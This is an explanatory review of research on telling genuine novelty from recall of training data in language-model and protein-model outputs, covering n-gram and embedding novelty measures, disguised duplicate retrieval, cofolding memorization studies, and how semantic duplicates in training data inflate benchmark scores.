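1. It looks up words 1 to 5 and finds no match, so it moves on to words 2 to 6, then 3 to 7, then 4 to 8.
2. Words 5 to 9, "at the end of the," match. It adds one word and looks up words 5 to 10.
3. The longer run does not match, so it drops the first word and looks up words 6 to 10.
4. It finds no further match there, in words 7 to 11 or in words 8 to 12, and stops.

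That takes nine look-ups instead of 36. Each look-up moves the start or the end of the window forward, so a text needs at most two look-ups per word, or 576 for a 288-word text. An optional setting also counts close paraphrases of a run as matches.

Lu and colleagues used the index to compare professional writers and historical figures with models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat. The reference corpus was RedPajama, a large collection of web text. Based on exact matches alone, people scored on average 52.2% higher than the models in novels, 31.1% higher in poems and 115.3% higher in speeches. Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" made no significant difference.

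A famous speech appears on many web pages, so its index would be zero if those pages were counted. Before scoring a human text, Lu and colleagues therefore removed documents that copied, quoted or cited it. This is sensible when the author wrote the words first, but a high score for a human text then means that the text is new apart from its own copies.

Lu and colleagues also counted how many documents contain the matches, which is probably more useful for detecting recall. Reducing L-uniqueness below 50% took an average of 13.4 documents for a machine text and 41.2 for a human one. If most of an answer matches one document, recall of that document is a plausible explanation, but the same number of matches scattered over 40 documents may just be common English phrases. They caution that even a strong match does not prove that a model memorized a particular document, since other documents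 may contain the same words.

### New compared with what?

The reference corpus can affect a novelty score as much as the text itself. Lu and colleagues compared three models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. Post-training seemed to make the models' language less original: the Creativity Index fell by an average of 30.1% when only exact matches counted, and by 8.9% when paraphrases counted too.

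Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Beyond Memorization*. They measured the share of n-grams that did not appear in the model's actual pre-training or post-training data. For the open model OLMo-7B, post-training raised the share of new 5-grams from 37.4% to 42.2% in story endings, from 52.0% to 55.9% in answers about unusual uses of tools, and from 41.3% to 70.5% in lines of poetry.

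They suggest that the corpora could explain the disagreement. In an invented example, a model writes 100 five-word runs before post-training and another 100 afterwards.

| Model | Runs in its training corpus | Further runs found only elsewhere on the web | New against the training corpus | New against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 40 | 5 | 60% | 55% |
| After post-training | 30 | 25 | 70% | 45% |

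In this example, the post-trained model repeats less of its training data but uses more phrases that are common on the web. Both results are correct, even though the first suggests more originality and the second suggests less.

It is uncertain whether this happened in the two studies. They also used different writing tasks and word sequences of different lengths, and Padmakumar and colleagues tested only one pair of models. Scoring the same outputs against both corpora would show how much the choice of corpus contributed.

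In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored the same plot summaries against two corpora. At L = 5, human summaries had an L-uniqueness of 0.65 against the first corpus and 0.48 against the second, while machine summaries had 0.47 and 0.26. Human summaries scored higher against both corpora, but machine summaries scored about as well against the first as human summaries did against the second.

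An evaluator who wants to detect recall should compare a model's output with its training corpus, since a comparison with web text measures something closer to historical novelty. Web text is also an unreliable substitute when the training data are secret. RedPajama's cutoff is two years earlier than GPT-4's, and GPT-4 also trained on private data, so many phrases from its training data would look new. Lu and colleagues instead built a reference corpus from the output of other recent models, which shows whether GPT-4 writes like those models but not whether it copies its training data. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a study of how n-gram novelty relates to human judgments of creativity, limits its main analysis to models with known training data for this reason.

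### New words without new ideas

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* also tests whether the Creativity Index recognizes original ideas. The researchers assembled creative and uncreative examples of three kinds and scored them with several measures. They report the index as an average over L, so its maximum is 1.

The index separated creative plot summaries from uncreative ones well, with scores of 0.72 and 0.53. Unconventional solutions to practical problems scored 0.76, and conventional ones scored 0.75. Accepted and rejected research paper submissions both scored 0.71. The researchers conclude that the index mainly reflects lexical diversity, or variety in word choice.

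In the practical problems, "Turn the screw with a coin" is a less usual solution than "Turn the screw with a screwdriver," but its wording is just as ordinary, so the index can miss the difference. The researchers had also rephrased all the solutions in a consistent style, which removed any differences in writing that might have helped the index. The success with plot summaries is less impressive than it looks, because people wrote all the creative summaries and language models wrote all the uncreative ones. The index may only have distinguished human writing from machine writing.

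The result for research papers is weaker evidence against the index because acceptance is only a rough label for originality. The researchers matched the papers on soundness and presentation, but reviewers accept and reject papers for many other reasons. The solutions to practical problems are a fairer test of the index.

The index also depends on the range of L. Against one corpus, the gap between human and machine summaries was 0.22 when the researchers used only L = 5, and 0.09 when they averaged over L = 5 to 11. Longer runs rarely match in anyone's writing, so including them brings all the scores closer to 1. Two published index values are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same corpus and range. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models using several novelty measures, including this index, and found that the novelty measures often correlated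 weakly or negatively with other measures of creativity.

An index that misses unconventional solutions could still detect copied text, which is closer to what an evaluator needs. But it can also miss recall, because a model that rewords a known solution can score highly. A new solution written in plain language can also score no better than a conventional answer.

The researchers tried to fix this by comparing concepts instead of words. They had a language model extract five core concepts from each answer and used embeddings to measure how far apart the concepts were. Unconventional and conventional solutions both averaged 0.402, so the score did not distinguish them. But the score measures how varied the concepts are within one answer, not how far the answer is from earlier ones, so this failure does not show whether embeddings can find a reworded copy in a training corpus.

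## Does comparing meaning find copies that word matching misses?

A search for shared word sequences will not connect the temperature problem with its share-price version, but comparing their embeddings might, because both problems require the same calculation. An evaluator can look for recall by measuring how far the embedding of a model's output is from that of the closest text in the training corpus.

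The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), which both have length 5, the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04 here. Semantic novelty is the smallest such distance between an output q and any item d in the corpus:

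semantic novelty(q) = minimum over all d of [1 − cos(q, d)]

Only the closest item counts, because a model needs only one source to copy from.

### From an output to a score

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, turned this idea into a test that works on a whole pre-training corpus. Most research on training data attribution tries to find the examples that caused an output. They asked instead whether the corpus contains any text close enough to be a candidate, and they treat an output as novel if it does not. Their method has five steps:

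1. They cut the corpus into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and compute an embedding for each chunk with a lightweight model called GIST.
2. They embed the output in the same way and retrieve the 100 chunks with the highest cosine similarity.
3. They cut the output and the candidates into pieces of equal length and compare the pieces with a second model, ColBERTv2. It gives every token its own embedding, pairs each token of the output with the most similar token of the candidate, and adds up the similarities. They repeat this for lengths from 50 to 500 tokens.
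4. For each piece of the output, they keep the score of the best match and divide it by the number of tokens, since longer pieces would otherwise score higher.
5. They divide the result by the average score of human-written text that has gone through the same steps.

The last step is necessary because the raw scores are hard to interpret. Even human text that is absent from the corpus shows some similarity to it, and the amount varies with the text's length and subject, probably because language is so repetitive.

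Suppose the human answers to a set of questions have an average similarity to the corpus of 0.60, and a model's answer has three pieces that score 0.54, 0.57 and 0.75 (all invented). Dividing by 0.60 gives 0.90, 0.95 and 1.25. The answer's overall score is the median, 0.95, so it is about 5% less similar to the corpus than the human answers. Davydov and colleagues call this ratio the calibrated similarity. A value below 1 means that the output is more novel than the human text.

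The third piece is 25% closer to the corpus than human text is and might be a copy, but the median doesn't show this, so someone looking for recall should also check the highest ratio.

The calculation also assumes that the human text is absent from the corpus. If the corpus contained copies of the human answers, their average might be 0.90 instead of 0.60. The three ratios would then be 0.60, 0.63 and 0.83, and the whole answer would look novel even though its text was unchanged.

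### Results from eight small models

The method requires the training data, so Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose developer, Hugging Face, published their pre-training corpora. From each family they used a model with 360 million parameters and one with 1.7 billion, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (further trained to follow requests). Preparing the corpora took about 8,000 hours on graphics processors. Computing all the results for one benchmark then took about an hour and a half.

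In the first experiment, the models were given the first 1,000 tokens of 1,210 Reddit posts and scientific papers and continued each one. Their continuations were about as close to the corpus as the human originals, or slightly closer. When the models wrote without such a prompt, their text was closer to the corpus than human text at every length tested, although the gap mostly narrowed in longer texts.

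Davydov and colleagues conclude that models draw on their training data over much longer spans than n-gram studies had suggested. Merrill and colleagues had found that 99% of a model's 100-token runs were new, but a run counts as new if a single token differs. Davydov and colleagues' comparison with human text may exaggerate the effect, though, because some of the gap could be a difference in genre. A model without a prompt tends to write text like most of its corpus, which here was largely educational web pages, while the human baseline consisted of Reddit posts and papers.

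The second experiment used three benchmarks: GSM8K, TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and OpenRewriteEval, which asks for a text to be rewritten. For the first two, only correct answers counted, because nonsense is also far from anything in the corpus. Correct GSM8K answers were about as close to the corpus as the benchmark's own reference answers. Correct TruthfulQA answers were mostly further from the corpus than the references. The smaller SmolLM2 models were more novel than the larger ones, and instruction tuning raised novelty. Significance tests in the paper show how widely the last two findings held:

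| Finding | Where it held | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models are more novel | SmolLM2 in five of six benchmark comparisons | Tuned SmolLM2 models on rewriting; SmolLM2 without a prompt, at most lengths; most SmolLM benchmark comparisons |
| Instruction tuning raises novelty | SmolLM2 on all three benchmarks; SmolLM on TruthfulQA | SmolLM on GSM8K; the larger SmolLM model on rewriting |

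Davydov and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the weaker abilities of the original SmolLM models. That does not explain why the size effect disappears when SmolLM2 writes without a prompt.

### Does a close answer mean recall?

In one GSM8K problem, a car covers 480 miles at 60 miles per hour, and the solver must find how long the same trip would take at half that speed. Nearly every correct solution halves 60 to get 30, then divides 480 by 30 to get 16 hours. Two students working independently would write almost the same lines, so a model's answer can closely resemble a training document without depending on it.

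Calibration partly corrects for this, because the reference answers are just as constrained. A ratio near 1 means the model's answers are no closer to the corpus than a person's, which is mild evidence against wholesale copying. But the model could still have recalled the method from a near-duplicate with different numbers. The ratios also don't show that GSM8K answers are closer to the corpus than TruthfulQA answers in absolute terms, since each benchmark has its own baseline. TruthfulQA questions allow many correct replies, so a model has more room to differ from the reference.

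Davydov and colleagues consider the effect of model size consistent with more memorization in larger models, which fits the longer word matches that Merrill and colleagues found. However, larger models may instead give the standard explanation more often, which is the one most documents contain.

The comparison also used a different set of questions for each model size. Only correct answers counted, which left 394 GSM8K answers from the larger SmolLM2 base model and 40 from the smaller one. Those 40 problems were probably among the easiest. The larger model also trained on more data, about 11 trillion tokens in several stages, while the smaller one trained on 4 trillion tokens in a different mix (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025, *SmolLM2*).

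The result for instruction tuning has a more serious problem, because the search covered only pre-training data. Ben Allal and colleagues tuned the SmolLM2 models on a collection that includes MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems with solutions. They chose MetaMathQA because it improved results on GSM8K. If a tuned model recalled a solution from that set, its answer could look novel.

Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour taught during tuning can score as novel. When they asked "How many people are in your family?", the tuned model replied that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. The reply's calibrated similarity was 0.52, about half the human level. The model almost certainly learned this stock reply during tuning, so the low score isn't evidence of generalization. Padmakumar and colleagues avoided this problem by searching the post-training data too, and still found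 that post-training raised n-gram novelty. The finding may therefore be right, but the experiment by Davydov and colleagues is weak evidence for it.

The search may have missed relevant pre-training data. The final stage of pre-training for the larger SmolLM2 model included AugGSM8K, an expanded version of GSM8K's training set. It made up 0.02% of the last trillion tokens, or about 200 million. Davydov and colleagues do not name it among the datasets they embedded.

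### A more novel answer that looks less accurate

Davydov and colleagues illustrate the effect of tuning with the question "What happens if you swallow gum?" The reference answer is that the gum will pass through your digestive system. The larger SmolLM2 base model answered that swallowing gum is not harmful, and that answer's similarity to the corpus was nearly five times the human baseline. The tuned version answered that gum can cause a blockage and that it is best not to swallow it. This answer's similarity was about half the baseline, so it scored as far more novel.

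Both answers passed the correctness filter, but the novel one, from the tuned model, looks less accurate. Swallowed gum normally passes through the body, as the reference says, and blockages are rare. Someone who read the tuned model's answer would be left with roughly the misconception that the question was meant to test. The filter removed nonsense but missed this misleading emphasis, and the novelty score didn't reflect it either.

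The warning was also probably not new to the model, since advice against swallowing gum is common. Length may explain part of the score, since the base model's answer has five words and the tuned model's has 28. On the question about family, the base model's four-word reply, "I have no comment," also scored more than four times the baseline. The method compares texts at the same maximum length, but this does not help when the whole answer is one short sentence.

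### The same problem in disguise

A novelty score also depends on whether the search finds the right document. In *MathNet*, Alshammari, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this with olympiad problems. One asks for every number n such that, for each divisor d of n, d + 1 either divides n or is prime. The researchers had a language model write increasingly disguised equivalent versions, then checked whether embedding models could find the equivalent among 117,088 problems. The table shows the results for a strong recent model, gemini-embedding-001, and an older one, all-mpnet-base-v2.

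| Disguise | Example | Ranked first, newer model | In the top ten, newer model | In the top ten, older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Different letters, conditions swapped | 11.4% | 96.9% | 91.1% |
| Medium | "Prime" becomes "has exactly two divisors" | 2.5% | 91.6% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | A theatre manager arranges n seats in rows | 0.01% | 53.7% | 5.7% |

Comparing meaning finds many copies that word matching misses, especially when they are lightly or moderately disguised. But the older model usually missed heavily disguised copies, and the newer one often did too. The theatre problem is a semantic duplicate of the original. If the corpus contained only the theatre version, a model that recalled its solution could receive a high novelty score.

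Davydov and colleagues checked whether 100 candidates were enough. The best match usually came from the first 20, and candidates ranked 90th to 100th were rarely the best. This suggests that a slightly longer list would change little, but the check cannot detect a disguised copy that the first model ranked thousands of places down.

The low figures for first place come instead from near-misses in the collection, which are problems that look like the original but have different mathematics. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, examined 500 of the searches and found that the planted near-miss came first in most failures. In one case, a near-miss identical to the original except for a reversed inequality had a cosine similarity of 0.860, while a true equivalent with renamed variables had 0.821 and came fourth. An evaluator using a threshold of 0.85 would flag only the near-miss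 as a copy, and one using 0.80 would flag both.

Semantic novelty can therefore be too low as well as too high. It is measured against the closest item in the corpus, which may cover the same topic but require a different solution. High similarity is thus better for finding possible copies than for confirming them, although Spiesberger and colleagues found that a substantial share of pairs with similarity above 0.8 were true semantic duplicates.

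These traps are deliberate and may be rarer in an ordinary corpus. Rashid and Kellis do not conclude that embeddings are poor in general, but they saw a similar weakness in a second test without planted traps. It used records of simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away. When any record of the same kind of task counted, the best embedding model ranked one first in 75% of searches, against 17% by chance. When the record also had to involve a different object and a different container, the model succeeded in 11%, against 14% by chance. With only 118 searches, that 11% is hard to distinguish from chance, but the model clearly relied on the objects more than on the procedure.

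Program code raises the same difficulty. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) gives an example of two algorithms that differ in one function and behave very differently, yet existing similarity measures, including embeddings, rate them as highly similar. Conversely, two programs that search a network can visit its points in the same way even though one uses a loop and the other calls itself. *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) points out that no single notion of similarity suits every task, since two programs may do the same job by different means. An evaluator who wants to detect recall has to decide whether a shared purpose is enough or the method must match too.

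Better embedding models should help find copies that word matching misses. *SABER-Math* (Georgiev, Drencheva et al., 2026) compared search methods on 1,000 mathematics problems and found that embedding models trained for reasoning did best. The weaker methods relied too much on formulas without capturing their meaning. Even the best models struggled in algebra and calculus, where much of the content is in symbols.

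Tracing an answer to its source is harder still than matching two problems. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) further trained nine language models on invented encyclopedia articles, so the researchers knew which article contained each fact. They then asked the models questions and searched for the source of each response. The best of 11 standard search methods placed the source in its top ten results 37.3% of the time on average. A ranking model trained for the task reached 52.2%. The researchers deliberately made the test difficult by including paraphrased articles and decoys on the same topics.

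Davydov and colleagues say they aim to find what is "definitively *not* attributable" to the corpus. That wording is too strong, because a search can miss a source that exists. Finding no close match makes recall less likely, and how much less depends on how well the search finds disguised copies.

### Why the scores are for groups

The car problem shows how unreliable a single score can be. The base and tuned versions of the larger SmolLM2 model both solved it with the same two calculations in nearly the same words, but the base model's answer scored 1.31 and the tuned model's scored 0.73. One answer therefore counts as less novel than human text and the other as more novel, although nothing in their wording suggests that one model recalled its answer and the other worked it out.

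Davydov and colleagues limit the measure to comparisons between groups of outputs for similar reasons. Because model and human answers differ in length, the method uses an average of the human scores for each benchmark and length instead of matching the answers piece by piece. That average gives little indication of how close a correct answer to a particular question should be.

A comparison with human judgment gives the group results some support. One person read 149 pairs of correct TruthfulQA answers from the base and tuned versions of the larger SmolLM2 model, without knowing which was which, and chose the more novel or creative answer in each pair. These choices agreed with the score in 83% of cases. However, there was only one judge, who was asked about creativity rather than recall.

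Even the novelty ranking of two groups can depend on the baseline. When Davydov and colleagues replaced the TruthfulQA reference answers with other approved answers, tuned models remained more novel than base models, but the larger of the two tuned SmolLM2 models went from less novel than the smaller one to more novel. Averaging over hundreds of answers reduces the effect of chance differences in wording, but it does not remove a bias that affects a whole group, such as the bias from leaving the tuning data out of the search.

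## How much do near-duplicates in the training data raise a score?

Once evaluators have found close matches in the training data, they can use stratification to estimate how much these matches helped the model. They group the test items by similarity to the closest training item and compare accuracy across the groups. If a model passes 80% of the programming problems that have a close match and 60% of those without one, the matches may have raised its score on the first group by about 20 percentage points.

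But the problems with close matches may also be easier, because people write about easy problems more often. Spiesberger and colleagues found that, in a set of programming-contest problems, the easier ones were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. An evaluator therefore needs some evidence that the groups are equally hard, and a study of protein structures shows how to look for it.

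### Familiar and unfamiliar proteins

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, or ligand, fits into a pocket on a protein. Cofolding programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues tested whether four of these programs could predict arrangements unlike those in their training data. They published the study first as *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025) and then as *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026). Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 structures released after 30 September 2021, when the programs' training data ends.

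A later release date does not make a structure new, since laboratories often publish structures that closely resemble older ones. For each test ligand, the researchers therefore found the most similar training example, using this score:

similarity = pocket coverage × overlap of the ligand poses

The score is pocket coverage, the percentage of the pocket that lines up with a pocket in the training structure, multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the two ligands overlap in volume and chemical features. If 90% of the pocket lines up and the overlap is 0.5, the score is 45. The score is low if either the pocket or the ligand is unlike the one in the training structure.

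A prediction counted as a success if it placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position and reproduced its contacts with the protein accurately. Success rates rose with similarity for all four programs. IPT's *Co-Folding Models* describes a nearly linear decline in success as structures become less familiar, to about 20% for the most novel poses. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports success rates of 29% for AlphaFold 3 and 21% for Protenix on 90 ligands with similarity scores below 20.

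The figures for the least familiar structures come from few cases, because three quarters of the ligands scored above 50. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, an online version of the benchmark, has 477 systems in its most similar group and only 76 in its least similar one. With 76 cases, a success rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

To check whether the unfamiliar structures were harder, Škrinjar and colleagues ran a conventional docking program, which places a ligand by calculating physical forces. When they gave it the protein's true shape and the pocket's location, it did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar ligands were not harder to place once the protein's shape was known. When they gave it AlphaFold 3's predicted protein instead, its success again depended on similarity. The exact shape of an unfamiliar pocket may therefore be harder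 to predict, which the first test could not detect because it used the true shape.

A simple copying program took the ligand's pose from the closest training structure, transferred it to the new protein, and adjusted it to remove collisions. On familiar structures, it came quite close to AlphaFold 3, especially when only the ligand's position counted. Copying could therefore produce much of AlphaFold 3's success on those structures, although this doesn't prove that AlphaFold 3 copies. An error made by all four programs is more suggestive of copying. They gave part of a ligand the wrong handedness, contradicting the formula they had received, and the result resembled the closest training example.

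The researchers conclude that the programs "largely memorize ligand poses from their training data." The results show that the programs depend strongly on similar examples, but accuracy would fall in much the same way if a program had learned general rules that work only near its training examples.

Two later results suggest that low accuracy on unfamiliar structures is not inevitable. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 on a single protein, with ligands unlike those in the training data. The programs put 90–92% of the ligands in the right part of the pocket, compared with 80% for conventional docking. This is a looser criterion than the one in Runs N' Poses, and one protein may not be typical. Clinical Laboratory International reports that a newer system, IsoDDE, succeeded on 50% of the least familiar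 group in Runs N' Poses, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. The figures come from the developer, Isomorphic Labs (2026).

The cutoff for calling a structure new matters here too. AlphaFold 3's developers used a threshold of 40% shared protein sequence when they validated the model. Škrinjar and colleagues found many pairs of structures below that threshold with the same overall shape, pocket and way of binding. An evaluator using this threshold would have counted these near-duplicates as unfamiliar and seen a smaller fall in accuracy.

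### Trivia and arithmetic

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, grouped language-model test questions by how often the training data linked the question to its answer. They used the Pythia models and the Pile, after checking that the tests shared no long runs of words with it. Their method works as follows:

1. They take short phrases from a question and from its correct answer, and keep the pairs with similar embeddings.
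2. They count how many documents in the Pile contain both phrases.
3. They divide this by the number of times the question phrase occurs, which gives a rough probability of the answer phrase.
4. They compare these probabilities with the ones the model assigns.

In an invented example, "capital of Australia" occurs 1,000 times, and 600 documents contain both that phrase and "Canberra," so the estimated probability of "Canberra" given the phrase is 0.6. Wang and colleagues rank all the phrase pairs by this estimate and again by the model's own probability. They call the Spearman correlation between the two rankings distributional memorization. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

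| Test | Agreement with the training data | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Strongest, above 0.35 for three-word phrases | Rises |
| MMLU, knowledge questions | Above 0.25 for three-word phrases | Falls |
| MMLU, reasoning questions | Generally weaker | Falls |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Not significant | No significant agreement |
| WMT (translation) | Not significant | No significant agreement |

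Grouping the questions by phrase counts alone would have given a different impression, because performance generally rose with the number of matching pairs on all four tests in models with more than about 410 million parameters. Wang and colleagues point out that this rise could reflect either more recall or better generalization from more relevant text. For example, someone who has read many translated documents should translate better even if none of them contains the test sentence.

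Another experiment fits their explanation. They had a language model rewrite the test instructions in wording that was either common or rare in pre-training data. OLMo-7B answered 36.4% of trivia questions correctly with the common wording and 29.8% with the rare wording. On GSM8K it did slightly better with the rare wording, but both scores were low (2.5% with the common wording and 3.1% with the rare).

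None of the Pythia models reached 5% on GSM8K, which makes the mathematics result hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues therefore grouped the questions using a measure of how closely the models' working resembled the reference solutions. The finding that reasoning depends mainly on generalization may not hold for models that can solve the problems.

The study also complicates the earlier finding that larger models copy more. In translation, larger Pythia models produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile. Wang and colleagues suggest that Merrill and colleagues found the opposite because they prompted the models with text resembling the training data, which may have encouraged copying.

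### Searching for reworded problems

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for the reworded problems that phrase counts can miss. They computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. The search then had two stages:

1. For each test problem, they found the 0.1% of training texts with the highest cosine similarity.
2. They took up to 100 of these from each of five datasets and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each was a semantic duplicate. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs it flagged.

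The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, the set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems. Fewer than 1% of the sampled texts with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with between 60% and 85% of those above 0.8.

As in the search for disguised olympiad problems, the closest text was often not the duplicate. It was a duplicate for only 28% of CodeForces problems, so most problems with duplicates had them further down the list.

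The judge also made mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own labels for 190 pairs. It recognized at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same problem, but it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, a problem with 100 candidates and no duplicates could have about five false alarms. The second judge should remove some of these. False alarms can't explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of the candidates sampled for MBPP were duplicates.

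Standard filters would have removed very few of the confirmed pairs:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Shared 50-character string (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These percentages probably make the filters look somewhat worse than they are. The Olmo team had already filtered the data before the search, so a filter that works well on verbatim copies had few left to remove. But the figures show that a corpus can pass the usual checks and still contain many reworded test problems.

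Some verbatim copies also remained in the training data. At least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic-grid benchmark, were in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards correct answers. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of such duplicates by adding some to a model's training data. They split three benchmarks in half, further trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewordings of one half, and tested it on the original problems from both halves. One of the benchmarks, MuSR, is a set of murder mysteries in which the model must choose between two suspects. To make its semantic duplicates, a program wrote new stories around the same underlying clues, sometimes changing clues that did not affect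 the answer.

They also tested the model on a related benchmark in each case. Shallow generalization would raise scores on both halves but leave the score on the related benchmark unchanged. The table shows how much this training changed the model's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Added training data | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
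| MuSR | New stories, same clues | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded puzzles | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded, with clues reordered and categories replaced | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates with new solutions | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

MuSR fits the description of shallow generalization best. Olmo 3 improved by about 20 points on its mysteries whether or not it had trained on a version of them, while its score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, barely changed. However, Olmo 3 scored only 28% on TrueDetective, and guessing would give about 24%. The problems are so hard for the model that it could improve at solving mysteries without scoring much higher.

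The improvement also depended on which model wrote the worked solutions in the training examples. The original solutions came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 92% of the mysteries. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote them, Olmo 3 reached about 82% instead of 87%. Part of the gain may therefore come from imitating a better solver, in addition to any benefit from the duplicated problems.

ZebraLogic gives less support. The related benchmark, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, so a model that gets better at logic grids would not necessarily score higher on it. Olmo 3 had also already trained on about half the puzzles, so it had seen many of those in the "other half". Semantic duplicates barely raised accuracy, and the most heavily altered ones lowered it. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the altered puzzles and their solutions had become too different from the test.

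The MBPP result is the hardest to reconcile with shallow generalization. Semantic duplicates raised the score on HumanEval, another set of short programming problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. The new solutions had an explanatory comment above each line of code, so they may have taught the model something useful about programming in general. Exact copies did not have this effect. The gains on MBPP are also uncertain, since each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and Olmo 3 already had semantic duplicates of every problem in its training data.

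In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether similar problems that weren't duplicates would raise scores as much as duplicates did. They trained Olmo 3 on the training texts closest to each benchmark, excluding duplicates. MuSR scores changed by between −0.7 and +2.6 points, MBPP rose by 2.4, and ZebraLogic fell by 14. They conclude that similarity of topic does not explain the gains from duplicates.

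This is reasonable for MBPP, where the neighbours were similar. For MuSR, the closest text had a similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers found nothing resembling a MuSR problem. The experiment therefore shows that loosely related text does not help, but not whether entirely new murder mysteries would. The results for the other half suggest they might, because the model had trained on no duplicates of those mysteries and still improved.

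### How many duplicates are realistic?

Training only on duplicates exaggerates their effect in an ordinary corpus, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a lower proportion. For MBPP, about 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to a test problem were duplicates, or 4 duplicates of each test problem per 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR because they had found no natural duplicates of it, so the comparison data would contain none.

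They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples. For a contaminated version of the training data, they replaced 500 of those examples with four semantic duplicates of each mystery in one half of the mysteries. A third version used exact copies instead. The table gives accuracy on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training data, after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
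|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points compared with ordinary data, and by 13 to 17 points on the duplicated half. An earlier summary of the research, *soft contamination*, gave a range of 13 to 19 points for mysteries without duplicates.

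The Olmo result is the weakest of the three. After five passes, the version trained on ordinary data scored 57.4%, slightly above the contaminated version's 56.5%. The ordinary version then fell to 51.0%, about the same as guessing between two suspects, while the contaminated version rose to 62.4%. If the ordinary version had kept its earlier score, the final gap would have been 5 points instead of 11.4. The duplicates may have prevented a decline as well as teaching the model to solve mysteries.

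The Qwen models provide better evidence because the versions trained on ordinary data also improved, yet the contaminated versions still scored about 10 and 11 points higher. Nobody outside the developer can inspect Qwen's original training data, but any earlier exposure would affect both versions equally. The contaminated Qwen3 model also did modestly better on TrueDetective, so its gain may not have been entirely shallow.

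It is harder to say whether the amount of duplication was realistic. Four duplicates per problem may be a reasonable estimate for MBPP, but together they made murder mysteries 5% of the training data. If each of MBPP's 257 test problems had 4 separate duplicates per 10,000 examples, about a tenth of the data would duplicate some MBPP problem. The true share could be much lower if one training example counts as a duplicate of several simple problems. Benchmarks with longer or more unusual problems probably have fewer duplicates, but Spiesberger and colleagues expect more duplicates in newer corpora because developers now deliberately generate rewordings as training data.

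### When duplicates help problems that have none

Stratification can miss the effect of near-duplicates when training on them also raises scores on the items without duplicates. In the MuSR experiment, Olmo 3 at first solved 66% of the mysteries in each half of the test. After training on new stories that reused the clues from one half, it solved 85.8% of that half and 86.2% of the other. Comparing only the scores after training would suggest that the duplicates had no effect.

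Suppose that a model would score a without any duplicates. Duplicates raise its accuracy on the whole benchmark by s, the spillover, and give a further gain d to the items they match. If the groups are equally difficult, then:

accuracy on items with duplicates = a + s + d

accuracy on items without duplicates = a + s

difference between the groups = d

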